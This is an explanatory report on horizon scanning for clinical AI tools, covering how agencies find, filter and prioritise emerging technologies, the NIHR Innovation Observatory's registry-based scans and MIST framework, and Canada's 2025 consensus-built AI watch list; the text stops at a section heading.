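# Horizon scanning for clinical AI tools before they reach health systems

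## What horizon scanning is and how a clinical AI tool reaches patients

Horizon scanning in health care is the organised search for new medicines, devices, tests and software before they spread through hospitals and clinics. Public agencies do it to give health systems time to train staff, set money aside, commission a trial, or decide to keep a product out. In recent years some of these agencies have added artificial intelligence to what they look for. A clinical AI tool is any AI product that clinicians or patients use for diagnosis, treatment, advice or record-keeping, whether or not the law treats it as a medical device. A scan limited to medical devices would therefore miss some of these tools.

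The formal definition of horizon scanning is a little wider than the everyday one. PPRI's *Horizon scanning*, an entry in a glossary on medicine pricing, includes technologies that are becoming obsolete as well as new ones, so an agency can also scan for things to stop paying for.

Agencies have a second term, early awareness and alert system, for the whole process that begins with finding a technology. The HTA Glossary defines it as a system that identifies new and emerging technologies, filters and prioritises them, assesses or predicts their impact, and passes the information on. (HTA is health technology assessment, the evaluation of a technology's benefits, harms, costs and wider effects to advise on its use or funding.) Packer, Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and Simpson explain in *The Evolution of Early Awareness and Alert Methods and Systems* (2012) that the field moved away from the older term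 "early warning" partly because many new technologies should be welcomed and a warning sounds like bad news. Usage still varies, and the Swedes who run a full alert system for medicines call it horizon scanning.

### One tool, step by step

Suppose a company with a dozen employees is writing software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The software issues the reports on the normal ones without a radiologist looking at the images first.

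The earliest trace of a clinical AI tool may be a line in a funding announcement or a poster at a radiology conference. Scanners call this a weak signal, an early and uncertain sign that somebody is developing a technology or starting to adopt it. Many weak signals come to nothing. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral (2026), in *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies*, cautions that some are detection errors, and that even a genuine signal leaves the technology's path and eventual impact uncertain.

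Whether an agency identifies the tool at this point depends on how it learns about new devices. *Mapping horizon scanning systems for medical devices* (Ormstad, Wild and colleagues, 2023) describes sixteen such systems, eleven of them active at the time. Five were reactive, meaning staff waited for hospitals, clinical experts or companies to contact them. Others did their own searches of journals, conference abstracts, trial registries, patents, funding databases and company websites. Six did both. A reactive unit would probably hear of the X-ray tool when a radiologist wrote in after a sales visit. Ormstad and colleagues found that these units mostly pick up devices already approved or close to the market.

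The source also affects how far the news can be trusted. *‘Early warning systems’ for identifying new healthcare technologies* (Robert, Stevens and Gabbay, 1999) sorts sources into primary (the manufacturer or inventor), secondary (knowledge that exists for other purposes, such as journals or expert opinion) and tertiary (other agencies' scans). The company making the X-ray tool can give the earliest notice, but with little detail and no assurance that anyone will adopt the tool. Another country's watch list gives better information, but later, perhaps after local hospitals have bought the product.

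The next step is filtration, in which the agency discards signals outside its remit. A unit that covers only medicines would drop the X-ray tool here, as would the Dutch programme among the sixteen, whose device scan covered only diabetes. The remit also depends on what counts as "emerging". INAHTA's *EuroScan*, a page from the international network of HTA agencies, counts a device as emerging before marketing, for six months after it, and for longer if the device has reached less than 10% diffusion or only a few centres. By that definition, the X-ray tool could be reporting on real patients in three hospitals and still be emerging. PPRI's stricter definition stops at the point of marketing.

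Prioritisation ranks the technologies that are left. INAHTA lists several grounds for moving a technology up, any one of which is generally enough, and the X-ray tool meets nearly all of them. Nobody yet knows its benefit or its value for money. The fee per film may be small, but the total cost could be large because hospitals take so many chest X-rays. A radiology department would have to reorganise its work, someone would have to be legally responsible for a missed tumour, and hospitals might adopt the tool much too fast. Ormstad and colleagues found explicit selection criteria in nearly all the systems but much less standardisation in the ranking, which is often done by a committee of clinicians who score each item from 1 to 5 or mark it high, moderate or low.

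A scan's performance can be measured by its sensitivity, the share of important technologies that it flagged, and its positive predictive value, the share of flagged technologies that turned out to be important. If a unit flags twenty tools, of which five prove important, and misses five other important tools, its sensitivity is 50% and its positive predictive value is 25%. Scanning more broadly raises sensitivity, but Robert and colleagues point out that it also takes more staff time, most of it spent on technologies that never become important.

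The agency writes an early assessment of each tool it selects, usually from limited evidence. For the X-ray software, the evidence might consist of the company's own accuracy figures from one hospital's archive, with no data on what happened to the patients. Robert and colleagues concede that early studies often measure the wrong outcomes and don't compare the new technology with the old, but they still think these studies are good enough to guide a first decision.

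The agency then reports its findings. In the systems that Ormstad and colleagues mapped, the readers were mainly either hospital managers and insurers' purchasing commissions or ministries and regulators; only a few systems wrote for patients or the public. The output ranges from an in-depth report on one device to a simple watch list. Most units continue to follow a technology's trials and regulatory status until it is in ordinary use, and move it up the list or remove it.

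### Four bodies and their separate questions

The scanning unit identifies tools that are coming, but it cannot approve or block them. A regulator decides whether the X-ray tool may be sold by checking its safety and performance for the use the manufacturer claims. The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in the United Kingdom. An HTA agency assesses whether the tool is worth using, given its cost and how it compares with what radiologists do now. The hospital or payer decides whether to buy it, given this year's budget and current staff.

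The answers can differ, as in a case recounted by Robert and colleagues. Dornase alfa, a drug for cystic fibrosis, went on sale to Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in December 1993. Reports followed a year later that the Australian committee that weighs effectiveness against cost had refused to reimburse it, and New Zealand's drug-subsidy agency also concluded that it was not worth the money.

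Sweden keeps the four jobs separate for medicines, as Eriksson, Wettermark and colleagues describe in *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* (2017). The European Medicines Agency handles applications for marketing authorisation. A national benefits agency judges value when it sets prices and reimbursement for outpatient prescriptions. County councils provide the care and pay the full cost of drugs for hospital inpatients. A small working group, mostly pharmacists, does the horizon scanning for all the counties.

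Elsewhere these roles overlap. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral's team counted more than thirty bodies with some say over health technology in the UK, and several do more than one kind of job. Many scanning units are also part of an HTA agency or a ministry. This makes it easy to assume that an AI tool on a scanning unit's watch list has passed some test. Being listed means only that the unit thinks the tool may matter.

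### What a drug leaves behind and software may not

A new drug is fairly easy to follow. The company runs phase II and phase III trials, which appear in public registries, then files for authorisation and receives a decision. The Swedish group plans its work around these milestones. It looks one to three years ahead, meets companies every year to review their pipelines, records each drug's predicted and actual filing dates, and starts an early assessment once the manufacturer has applied to the European Medicines Agency. Scanners know where to look for the drugs that remain in development, though many fail along the way. Robert and colleagues cite an estimate from the late 1970s that of 10,000 compounds synthesised, ten reached human testing and one reached the market.

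Devices are harder to scan for than drugs, and software is probably the hardest. Many device makers are small firms, and Ormstad and colleagues note that outsiders cannot predict when or whether one of them will start a regulatory application. Low-risk devices may need no clinical trial, so they may never appear in a trial registry. Products typically last only 18 to 24 months before they are updated or replaced. Outsiders may also be unable to see the records that regulators hold. In *Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Beyer and colleagues (2023) contrasted the FDA's public device databases with the European Union's, which the public could not search at that time. They conclude that methods for spotting new drugs do not carry over directly to devices. People scanning for devices rely heavily on material that manufacturers publish, which is their main source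 up to half the time.

Whether an AI product legally counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer claims for it. The same X-ray company could therefore sell some products that count as medical devices and others that don't.

The version above is an autonomous diagnostic, meaning it issues a result without a clinician interpreting the data first. Because such a tool makes an explicit medical claim, it is the most likely kind to appear in a regulator's records.

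If the software instead marks a suspicious shadow and leaves the reading to the radiologist, it is clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Only some of these products count as devices.

Or the company could sell an LLM assistant, a program built on a large language model (AI that produces text), to draft the radiologist's report or explain it to the patient. The best-known kind is the AI scribe, which turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. If the maker claims only that the product saves typing, it may reach the clinic without a trial registration, a device application or an authorisation. A scanning unit that relied on records of these would then miss it, however many doctors were using it.

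Software also keeps changing after health systems start using it. A manufacturer can agree a predetermined change control plan with the regulator that sets out which changes it may make to an AI tool and how it will check them. For tools not covered by device law, there is no such plan to consult, and a year-old assessment may no longer describe the current product.

### Where the field came from

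The idea of horizon scanning is largely Dutch. According to Packer and colleagues, the researchers David Banta and Annetine Gelijns argued in the 1980s that health systems should stop waiting for a technology's consequences before responding to it, and proposed what they called an early warning system. The Netherlands had one running by 1988.

Britain had its own reasons to want a horizon scanning system. A 1999 review for the NHS by Robert and colleagues counted 62 different replacement hip joints on sale in the UK, usually with no peer-reviewed evidence that a given model was better than the alternatives. The review also reported that surgeons in Sweden, which kept a national register of hip operations, had used a bone cement called Boneloc on 15 patients by the time its high failure rate came to light there, while British surgeons had used it on 1,800.

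Their review combined a literature search, telephone interviews with the people running or planning such systems in six countries, a multi-round survey of 37 experts, and nine retrospective case studies. It found no proven method for spotting new technologies. The closest thing to agreement was that experts are indispensable, along with specialist journals, FDA applications, conference abstracts and contact with companies. The case studies were somewhat encouraging. For instance, the arrival of dornase alfa was foreseeable in January 1993 and perhaps as early as February 1991. But any source looks more useful in hindsight, so the review recommended that future systems record where each tip came from so that somebody could check later.

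England opened its National Horizon Scanning Centre in 1998. An attempt to set up a single European system had failed in 1993, but a 1997 workshop in Copenhagen revived the idea in a more modest form, in which agencies would share their findings. This led to a network called EuroScan, which was agreed in early 1998 and had formally started by October 1999 (Simpson, Packer and colleagues, 2008, *Early identification and assessment of new and emerging health technologies*). Ten agencies belonged that December, one of them Canadian. In 2017 the network became a legal entity named International HealthTechScan. Its members are mainly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Horizon Scanning A Matter Of Collaboration* (2022).

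The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University now does the UK's national horizon scanning. Its latest public award runs for five years from April 2026 and covers digital technologies as well as medicines, diagnostics and devices, according to European Medical Journal's *Newcastle University wins £22m UK’s NIHR health tech award*.

### Where to put the effort

The 1999 review also noted that earlier warnings are less precise, a problem that persists. The health economist Martin Buxton had described this problem as a paradox: it is always too early to evaluate a new technology until suddenly it is too late. The review estimated that research planners need at least three years' notice, while buyers of services might manage with six months.

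The literature on clinical AI contains four competing views on what a scanning unit should work on next. Some would scan products in development, following them up the technology readiness scale (from 1 for basic research to 9 for proven in use), because only early notice leaves time to prepare. Others would choose products by consensus, because there are far more than anyone can examine and clinicians, patients and the public are the best judges of which ones matter. A third group would track hazards and actual use, because dangers appear in incident reports and in how staff use a tool, which may differ from what its maker planned. Others would reassess products after entry, because a single assessment beforehand is not enough for software that keeps changing.

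Few people hold only one of these views, and agencies combine them. Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and colleagues (2012) found that the methods of EuroScan's members varied with each agency's resources and what its customers wanted. The resources are usually small. When Ormstad and colleagues surveyed the field, the Innovation Observatory had 60 staff, but most of the units they found had between two and six, many of them part-time, so time spent on patents leaves less time for incident reports.

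## The case for scanning products in development

The case for scanning early starts with how slowly hospitals adopt new diagnostics. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a 2019 estimate that a new diagnostic technology takes about ten years to become routine in the NHS. The reasons include limited clinical evaluation, tight budgets and a fragmented system. A health system can work on most of these in advance if it knows what is coming. Developers leave records long before they have anything to sell, as they apply for grants, file patents, register trials and submit documents to regulators. Much of this is public, so a unit that searches it methodically should learn of a product years before the first sales visit.

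The Innovation Observatory, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), has developed this view in detail. The view also has political backing. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues recount that an independent review in 2016 recommended that the NHS build a better scanning process, especially for products other than medicines, and that the health secretary gave an NHS body that job in 2018.

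### The trail a product leaves

The first public trace of the company with the chest X-ray software is probably a grant. The NIHR Innovation Observatory's *IO NIHR Funding Report* (2024) reviews the awards that four UK funders made between 2021 and 2024: two research councils, the innovation agency Innovate UK and a centre for alternatives to animal research. It also covers upcoming funding opportunities in the UK and the US, where it found substantial money for diagnostics and AI. A grant record shows who is working on what and roughly since when, but not whether the work will lead to a product.

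Patents come next, if the company files any. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and three co-authors recommend two free databases in their May 2026 framework. Lens.org holds over 150 million patent records from 106 jurisdictions, and PATENTSCOPE, which the World Intellectual Property Organization runs, is the most up-to-date source for international applications. Analysts use them more to see which kinds of invention are on the rise, and where, than to find single products.

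Once the company tests its software on patients, it may register a trial. The registry entry is the most useful trace for a scanner because it usually names a sponsor, a condition, a location and dates. The Observatory built a free tool, ScanMedicine, that searches more than eleven national registers, including those of the United States and the European Union. Regulators' files, such as the FDA's public device databases, come next.

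The Observatory already runs this kind of search routinely for medicines. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* describes how its staff keep a database of medicines that might launch in the UK or EU within about five years. They fill it from trial registries, press releases and regular meetings with companies, and check it against UK PharmaScan, a database of medicines in development. O'Keefe, Green and colleagues (2025), in *IOATLAS*, count 693 briefings between 2017 and 2021 that entered the appraisal programmes of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's health technology assessment agency. That number is little evidence of accuracy, but it does show that a national agency can rely on this sort of intelligence. The Observatory still has to show that the method works for software.

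### MIST, horizon by horizon

The MedTech Innovation Scanning Techniques (MIST) framework covers devices, diagnostics and digital products. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral's team built it from a review of scanning methods, a map of UK decision-makers and its members' involvement in several national and international scanning initiatives. MIST uses two older models. The Three Horizons model, from late-1990s strategic management, divides the future into near, middle and far. The Rumsfeld matrix sorts uncertain events by whether anyone can predict them and whether anyone can see them. MIST adds a link to technology readiness levels (TRLs), so that a product's maturity determines where a scanner should look for it.

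A unit using MIST first chooses a topic. It then picks a horizon, which determines the range of TRLs, and selects suitable sources and methods.

| Horizon | TRL | What is happening | Time to market | Where to look | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 1–3 | An idea, early experiments, a patent, first funding | Very broad; 5–15 years according to O’Keefe and colleagues | Patents, funding sites, news, specialist press, preclinical papers | Text mining, clustering, maps of related terms, expert surveys |
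| Transitional | 4–7 | Human trials, from pilot to pivotal | The stage itself lasts 2–10 years | Ongoing trials, funding sites, news, regulators, conference proceedings, policy documents | Rapid reviews, publication analysis, expert workshops, scenarios |
| Imminent | 8–9 | Regulatory submission, approval, monitoring after launch | Under 3 years, plus the time after launch | Late-phase trials, manufacturers' websites, regulators, specialist press | Rapid reviews, expert workshops, patient surveys |

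In the emerging horizon, traces are plentiful but most lead nowhere, so MIST has analysts look for patterns across many records. In one example, analysts took records of preclinical studies of fluorine-18, a radioactive tracer for PET scans, from the medical literature database Embase. They drew a network of terms that occur together, with bigger dots for more frequent terms. The biggest dots were predictable terms such as "synthesis" and "tumor uptake". A few small dots at the edge were about brain inflammation after prolonged seizures, which suggested a niche use that was only starting to develop. Interpreting the network required people who knew the field.

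Scanners can follow trials in the transitional horizon, but they don't know whether the trials will succeed or whether funding will last. At this stage, MIST adds forecasting to searching. Staff and stakeholders ask how likely the technology is to emerge, how disruptive it would be and how ready the health service is. They can then write scenarios for the most important technologies.

Uncertainty about whether the product will arrive is lowest in the imminent horizon, but a regulator may still refuse approval, or an HTA agency may find the product too expensive for what it does. The team also mentions undetected design faults, such as a sensor that reads the skin but was not designed for all skin colours. A scan at this stage usually starts with a rapid review of published studies. Staff then search as many sources as they can and screen the results, treating a product that turns up more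 than once as a stronger signal.

The times to market are the weakest part of the scheme. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral's team acknowledges that they assume linear development and secure funding. The Observatory's publications also give inconsistent times. O’Keefe and colleagues put the transitional horizon at zero to seven years before market access, so a planner told that an AI tool is "transitional" could reasonably expect it within months or not for several years.

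The problem is worse for software, because a developer can skip stages. A start-up that builds a note-taking assistant on another company's language model does little basic research and may not need a patent or a pivotal trial. The MIST paper lists new digital health products among the surprises of the emerging horizon, because they can appear rapidly and almost unexpectedly, without long research and development. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to give early notice. The team presents MIST as a first version and has not yet formally validated it.

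### Noise and silence

MIST borrows the terms "noise" and "silence" for two ways a search can fail. Noise is "the retrieval of irrelevant signals", and silence is the failure to retrieve relevant ones. Noise corresponds roughly to a low positive predictive value, and silence to a low sensitivity.

Much medical AI research describes tools that are far from clinical use. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review, graded 1,263 studies by readiness and placed 936 of them (74%) at technology readiness level 4 or below. Only 302 had tested a model outside the setting where it was developed, and 25 (2%) had integrated one into clinical practice. Nearly half of the models were built from versions of one public dataset, MIMIC. The yearly number of development and prototype studies rose from 184 in 2021 to 274 in 2023. A scanning unit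 that followed up every intensive care model in the literature would spend nearly all its time on software that no hospital was about to use.

MIST deals with noise by bringing in clinicians and other experts early to rank signals by strength and maturity. Silence, when a search finds nothing, is harder to deal with because it has more than one possible explanation. There may be a real gap in research or funding, or the searchers may have used the wrong words, which Garcia Gonzalez-Moral's team says often happens with innovations whose vocabulary hasn't settled. The team suggests also searching the emerging horizon for anything on its way, and using maps of related terms to find out what people are calling the innovation.

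Noise is also easier to notice than silence, because staff have to read and discard irrelevant records but never see the relevant ones that the search missed. A unit under pressure will therefore tend to reduce noise without addressing silence.

### Tools for the scanners

Before they start searching, staff have to decide what to record about each technology. O'Keefe and colleagues say that building and piloting a template takes the Observatory about two weeks and would take a new centre far longer. To shorten this work, they built IOAtlas, a free web app. A user picks a type of scan and a horizon, and the app produces a spreadsheet with the matching data fields and sources. The 148 defined fields come from 24 earlier scans (16 of devices, diagnostics or digital products and eight of medicines), with duplicates merged. To compile the 149 sources, the team started with an older EuroScan toolkit,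 added 99 that analysts had used in those 693 briefings, and asked an international group of scanning bodies to check the list.

The Observatory's fields show that it expects technologies to have trial and regulatory records. Of the 148 fields, 26 concern clinical trials and 19 concern regulation, so a tool with neither would leave up to 45 blank. Descriptions of the method focus mostly on formal records, but 68 of the 149 sources are media, including newspapers, blogs, trade publications and press releases. Another 30 are journals and 15 are regulators.

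The Observatory had nine staff in 2017 and has nearly 70 now, according to O'Keefe's April talk, *Building Automation and AI into Horizon Scanning at the NIHR Innovation Observatory* (2026). It also uses AI in its scanning. Its data warehouse, OpenScan, pulls trial records from registries around the world, removes duplicates and sorts them into fixed fields. A machine-learning tool then scores each trial on its title and summary, and keeps re-ranking the trials until it reaches a threshold. A newer program, RevU, uses generative AI to screen trial records and papers. Staff write a prompt specifying the patients, intervention, comparison and outcome of interest, and RevU does the screening on its own, though staff can override its decisions.

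O'Keefe gave no accuracy figures for any of these tools. For screening software, the important figure is the number of relevant records that fall below the threshold, because nobody may ever read them. Acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, is one way to check without redoing all the work. People examine a sample of the AI's decisions and accept the batch if they find few enough errors. *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) set out to explore whether this is feasible for AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry.

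There is also the matter of telling readers what the software did. O’Keefe, Eastaugh and Marshall (2026), in *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, went through 14 guidance documents and a UK government transparency standard, extracted 139 recommendations and boiled them down to 46 things a scan should report about its use of AI. Fourteen describe the system itself, seven cover process and validation, and three cover risk. The list reflects the three authors' judgement, as they say themselves, and no wider group has agreed it. (*Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* proposes a checklist for scans in general.)

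If these tools work well, the Observatory can run much broader searches, because reading irrelevant records will take little effort. The tools would help a lot with noise but much less with silence, because RevU can only screen records that a search has already retrieved from the sources someone chose to search.

### What the AI scans found

The Observatory has applied its methods to AI itself, first in a 32-page report by Forsythe, Green and colleagues (2023). An accompanying dashboard from December 2023 added an analysis of FDA approvals of AI devices from 1995 to 2023 (NIHR Innovation Observatory, *Meet the Team*). *A Horizon Scan of Algorithms Used in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Forsythe, Green and colleagues, July 2024) examined the same data more closely, without a new search.

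The team searched ClinicalTrials.gov for trials from August 2020 to August 2023, and reviewers kept 2,060 of the 4,988 results. The trials they kept ranged from about TRL 3, the first clinical tests, to monitoring after launch, so the scan covered what MIST calls the transitional and imminent horizons. For the 2024 report, the team extracted the exact condition, type of algorithm and funder from the trials with sites in the UK and Europe.

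The UK contributed 122 trials to the funding analysis. Lung cancer led with six, followed by colorectal cancer and heart failure with five each. In Europe, where the team had time to cover only four broad disease areas, colorectal cancer led with 29 trials, followed by breast cancer (18), stroke (12), lung cancer (11) and heart failure (10). The report names the same five conditions as the leaders in the UK, but its appendix lists only two UK trials in breast cancer, fewer than in COVID-19 (four) or skin cancer (three). These counts are small enough that one hospital's research programme could change the ranking.

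The team put most emphasis on how little the trials disclosed about their algorithms. Of the 122 UK trials, 103 (84%) gave no details of the algorithm. This was more common among trials with industry funding (20 of 22) than among the rest (83 of 100). Of the 77 trials that used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, 60 did not name the specific algorithm. Forsythe and colleagues suggest trade secrecy and data security as possible motives and argue that the gaps prevent outsiders from judging the technology. They worked only from the registry entries, so some developers may have described their algorithms elsewhere.

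The complaint is fair, though "neural network" in a registry entry would not tell a hospital very much. A buyer would learn more from knowing who sees the output and whether a clinician checks it before it affects a patient. *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* proposes sorting trials by who interacts with the AI: patients, health professionals, carers, several of these at once, or nobody. If registries recorded this in a standard field, someone scanning them could pick out the autonomous diagnostics in minutes.

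Bodies outside industry paid for 82% of the UK trials, which Forsythe and colleagues read as a "strong commitment to unbiased research". It may equally mean that companies register few trials of the products they intend to sell. An older study, *Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Trials in the Field of Healthcare*, also found that industry sponsored a smaller share of AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov than of trials in other areas. If companies do register few such trials, the registry covers university research well but gives a poor view of the commercial pipeline, which health systems most need to see.

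By July 2024 the data were eleven months old. Products in this field rarely last longer than two years, so the scan's information on some tools was probably half a product generation out of date when it was published.

### The scan under its own rules

The team published its search terms and selection criteria in full, which makes it possible to work out what they let through.

The list had nine search phrases, including "artificial intelligence", "neural network", "deep learning", "natural language processing" and "intelligent device". None contained "large language model", "generative AI", "chatbot" or a product name. The search would still have found a trial of an "AI chatbot" because of the "AI", but it could have missed a trial whose record used only "ChatGPT" or "large language model". This scan probably missed few trials as a result, since ChatGPT had been public for only nine months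 when the search window closed, but the same list would miss far more today.

The selection criteria included being a regulated medical device, digital health technology or diagnostic, as defined in the EU's device and diagnostics regulations, and affecting the individual patient through diagnosis, treatment or risk assessment. The reviewers excluded trials of AI for training health professionals, trials aimed at improving hospital-level outcomes, and patient information tools that were not meant to improve health.

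By this standard, the X-ray company's autonomous product would easily qualify, and so would the version that marks a shadow for the radiologist. The LLM assistant that drafts the radiologist's report might not, because it may not be a medical device. An assistant that explains the report to the patient counts as an information tool, so it would qualify only if the trial's sponsor claims a health benefit. Most AI scribes would fail for the same reason as the drafting tool.

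Scheduling tools are perhaps the most worrying omission. Software might reorder a hospital's queue of unread scans so that the department gets through them faster. If its trial measured waiting times across the hospital, the reviewers would have had grounds to exclude it, even though it could harm an individual patient by moving their cancer scan to the back of the queue. Leaving out staff training is easier to defend because teaching tools aren't used in patient care. But that distinction is blurring, since a junior doctor can use the same LLM assistant to revise for an exam and to look up a dose.

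These rules are sensible for someone who wants to know which AI devices are in trials, and without them the reviewers would have had too many marginal cases to handle. But the rules follow the boundaries of device law, so the scan is most likely to drop the tools that a regulator is least likely to see.

Forsythe and colleagues found only one UK trial in a gynaecological condition (polycystic ovary syndrome) and one in blood cancer, the UK's fifth most common cancer. They took such low numbers to indicate areas of unmet need or openings for developers. That may be right, but MIST, which the Observatory published two years later with one of the same authors, tells scanners to check first whether an empty result comes from the search. The reviewers reported discarding 2,928 trials, but the number that their nine search phrases missed is unknown. They could have estimated it by checking whether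 AI tools already in NHS use appeared in the results.

### Generative AI gets its own scan

The Observatory returned to the subject in May 2025 with *A Horizon Scan of Emerging Generative AI-Enabled Technologies for use in Healthcare* (Lanyi, Twentyman et al., 2025). Three of its six authors, Forsythe, Green and Mkwashi, had also worked on the earlier scans. The team identified technologies through clinical trial registries and UK funding bodies, according to *Generative AI-Based Technologies* (NIHR Innovation Observatory, 2025), the dashboard that presents the results.

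This design fixes two faults of the earlier one. It searches for generative AI directly, so it can find LLM assistants even when their records don't mention "AI". It also searches funding records, which can identify projects before anyone has registered a trial. This matters for a technology that was still young. The Observatory deserves credit for noticing the gap and giving generative AI its own scan within two years of the first report.

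Both kinds of source, however, are records of research. They will include a university team that wins a public grant to test a chatbot for people with diabetes, but may not include a company that raises private money, licenses a language model and sells an AI scribe directly to GP practices.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* cites a review from late 2024 that found only five published trials of large language models (LLMs) in health care. More trials have followed, and some LLM tools now have the kind of published record that the Observatory's method needs. For example, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial, in which whole groups are assigned to use a tool or do without it. The public started using LLMs before this evidence was available, and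 a UK government call for evidence on regulating AI in health care reported that nearly one in ten people use AI chatbots for health advice.

### What a registry cannot show

Even for tools that do enter a trial, registries give only a rough count. *Beyond the Growth* searched the World Health Organization's portal, which combines registries from many countries, and found 596 AI trials between 2011 and 2025. Forsythe and colleagues included more than three times as many from a single registry over three years. The two teams used different search terms and definitions of an AI trial, so a ministry that based its budget on either count would be relying on those choices. Trends within one consistent search are more reliable. *Beyond the Growth* counted 159 new trials in 2024, more than a quarter of its fifteen-year total, and the search method is very unlikely to account for that concentration.

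A registry entry also describes a plan to test a tool on certain patients. *Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Trials in the Field of Healthcare* found that most of the AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov reported no results after they finished, and that small, single-centre trials dominated. A scanner who finds the X-ray software there learns that it exists and where its makers are testing it, but may never learn from the registry whether it missed tumours.

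Sponsors don't always register their trials. In *Generative AI intervention clinical trials*, a letter to a surgical journal, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) called for generative AI trials to be registered in advance, arguing that poor disclosure could mislead people and cause harm. If more journals and funders required registration in advance, the Observatory's search would improve at no cost to the Observatory.

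Better registration would not help with tools that nobody tests in a trial, however, and this is the method's main limitation. Someone who types their symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot is using a product that its maker may never have presented as a medical tool. Newspapers cover these chatbots constantly, and IOAtlas has 68 media sources, so a scanner would almost certainly have heard of them. But neither press reports nor trial registries record when a GP practice starts to rely on one.

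## The case for choosing by expert and public consensus

Singapore's health technology assessment body, the Agency for Care Effectiveness, set up a horizon scanning system in 2020. *Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the next four years the agency's staff identified 1,703 medical technologies in databases and manufacturers' submissions and completed in-depth assessments of 20. Digital health products were the largest group, growing from 26% of the total in 2020 to 31% in 2023.

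Finding technologies is fairly easy, and automated searching will make it easier, but no agency can examine more than a small fraction of what it finds. The main argument for consensus is that much depends on who picks that fraction. The choice involves values as well as facts, and patients and nurses have as much standing as analysts to decide whether to focus on tools that reduce doctors' typing or tools that shorten patients' waits for scans. A group also brings knowledge that registries lack. For example, a family doctor can report that half her colleagues already use an AI scribe.

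Ng and colleagues checked Singapore's choices against a 2022 list of the top ten technology trends from the Canadian agency CADTH, since renamed Canada's Drug Agency. Fourteen of the 20 assessments (70%) fell within the Canadian trends. Five covered diagnostic AI, four point-of-care tests, two companion diagnostics (tests that show whether a particular drug suits a patient), two wearables and one remote monitoring. Clinicians and policymakers also gave positive feedback. This is decent evidence that the reports were relevant but weak evidence that the agency picked the right 20. Singapore uses the Canadian agency as its reference, so some agreement was likely, and both agencies could have missed the same technologies. A proper test would follow up the 1,683 candidates that Singapore did not choose.

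### How Canada chose ten items

The *2025 Watch List* (2025) from Canada's Drug Agency is a well-documented example of the consensus method. The agency advises Canada's governments on drugs and health technologies and publishes a watch list each year. It devoted the 2025 list to AI.

In July 2024 the agency invited five outside advisers, one of them a patient. Staff then searched the medical literature, news articles and industry reports for AI technologies and related issues that could substantially affect Canadian health care within five years. An item qualified if adopting it would require new or altered resources, policies or procedures. The search produced about 30 items. Staff merged, split and removed some, and the advisers reviewed the result. Judging by the report's appendices, 12 technologies and nine issues reached the final stage.

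The agency chose among them by adapting the method of the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together as equals to agree on research priorities. The Alliance usually begins by surveying those groups about the questions they want answered. The Canadian version began with the list that staff and advisers had drawn up, so participants had less influence over which topics were considered.

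The workshop took place online over half a day in November 2024. Seventeen people attended, of whom five were patients or caregivers. The others included clinicians, health service managers, a ministry official and a computer scientist. Each participant had ranked the items alone beforehand. In three small groups, they then named their highest and lowest choices and gave their reasons. Staff combined the groups' rankings and led a discussion until the participants agreed on five technologies and five issues:

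| Technologies | Issues |
|---|---|
| AI for notetaking | Privacy and data security |
| Tools for clinical training and education | Liability and accountability |
| AI for disease detection and diagnosis | Data availability, quality and bias |
| AI for disease treatment | Data sovereignty and governance |
| AI for remote monitoring | Environmental costs |

The agency numbers the items but says that the order means nothing.

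Consensus can select a technology before anyone has found a trial or a regulator's file for it. The Canadian participants kept the first technology, AI notetaking, because clinicians wanted it and some products were already in use. The Innovation Observatory's scan of trial registries would have dropped most AI scribes.

However, the group was small and had gaps. The agency approached several Indigenous organisations, including Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami and the First Nations Information Governance Centre, but could not partner with any of them, which it calls a major limitation. Their absence matters more because the participants chose data sovereignty as an issue, and the agency credits Indigenous organisations with leading the work on it. Experts also tend to have commercial ties. One adviser and one participant declared links to Signal 1, which makes an AI early warning system. The agency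 published these interests, which is probably the best it could do, since it would struggle to find many people who know clinical AI well and have no stake in it.

### What the participants left out

The agency also published the discarded items with notes on the discussion. The seven technologies left out were staff scheduling, other administrative tasks, prognosis and risk prediction, error reduction, shared decision-making, public health surveillance and personalised medicine. Participants rarely disputed that these could matter, and more often said the health system wasn't ready or the problem wasn't pressing. For instance, they thought AI for shared decisions between patients and doctors might have a significant impact but seemed far off.

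Participants noted that prognosis tools had become more accurate, but that some models were unstable or poorly calibrated, meaning that the risks they predict don't match how often the events happen. They also worried that error-reduction tools could introduce new errors. These are good reasons for a hospital not to buy such a tool yet, but they are also reasons for an agency that is supposed to alert hospitals to keep watching, because somebody may buy a badly calibrated model whether or not it is on a list.

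The four discarded issues were copyright, the redeployment of health care resources, alignment with societal values, and overreliance on AI. Participants spent a long time on overreliance. Some had seen it happen, and described a rural service with frequently changing doctors where the AI turned out to be wrong and staff stopped using it. Others thought it was too early to worry, or that the problem was too hard to measure. One clinician argued that doctors would adapt, as they had to ECG readers and CT scanners. Participants also discussed overreliance on scribes, where a doctor who fills the time saved with other work and trusts the note without reading it could harm a patient. The group linked this to liability, which made the list, but did not list overreliance separately.

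### Categories, products and a late arrival

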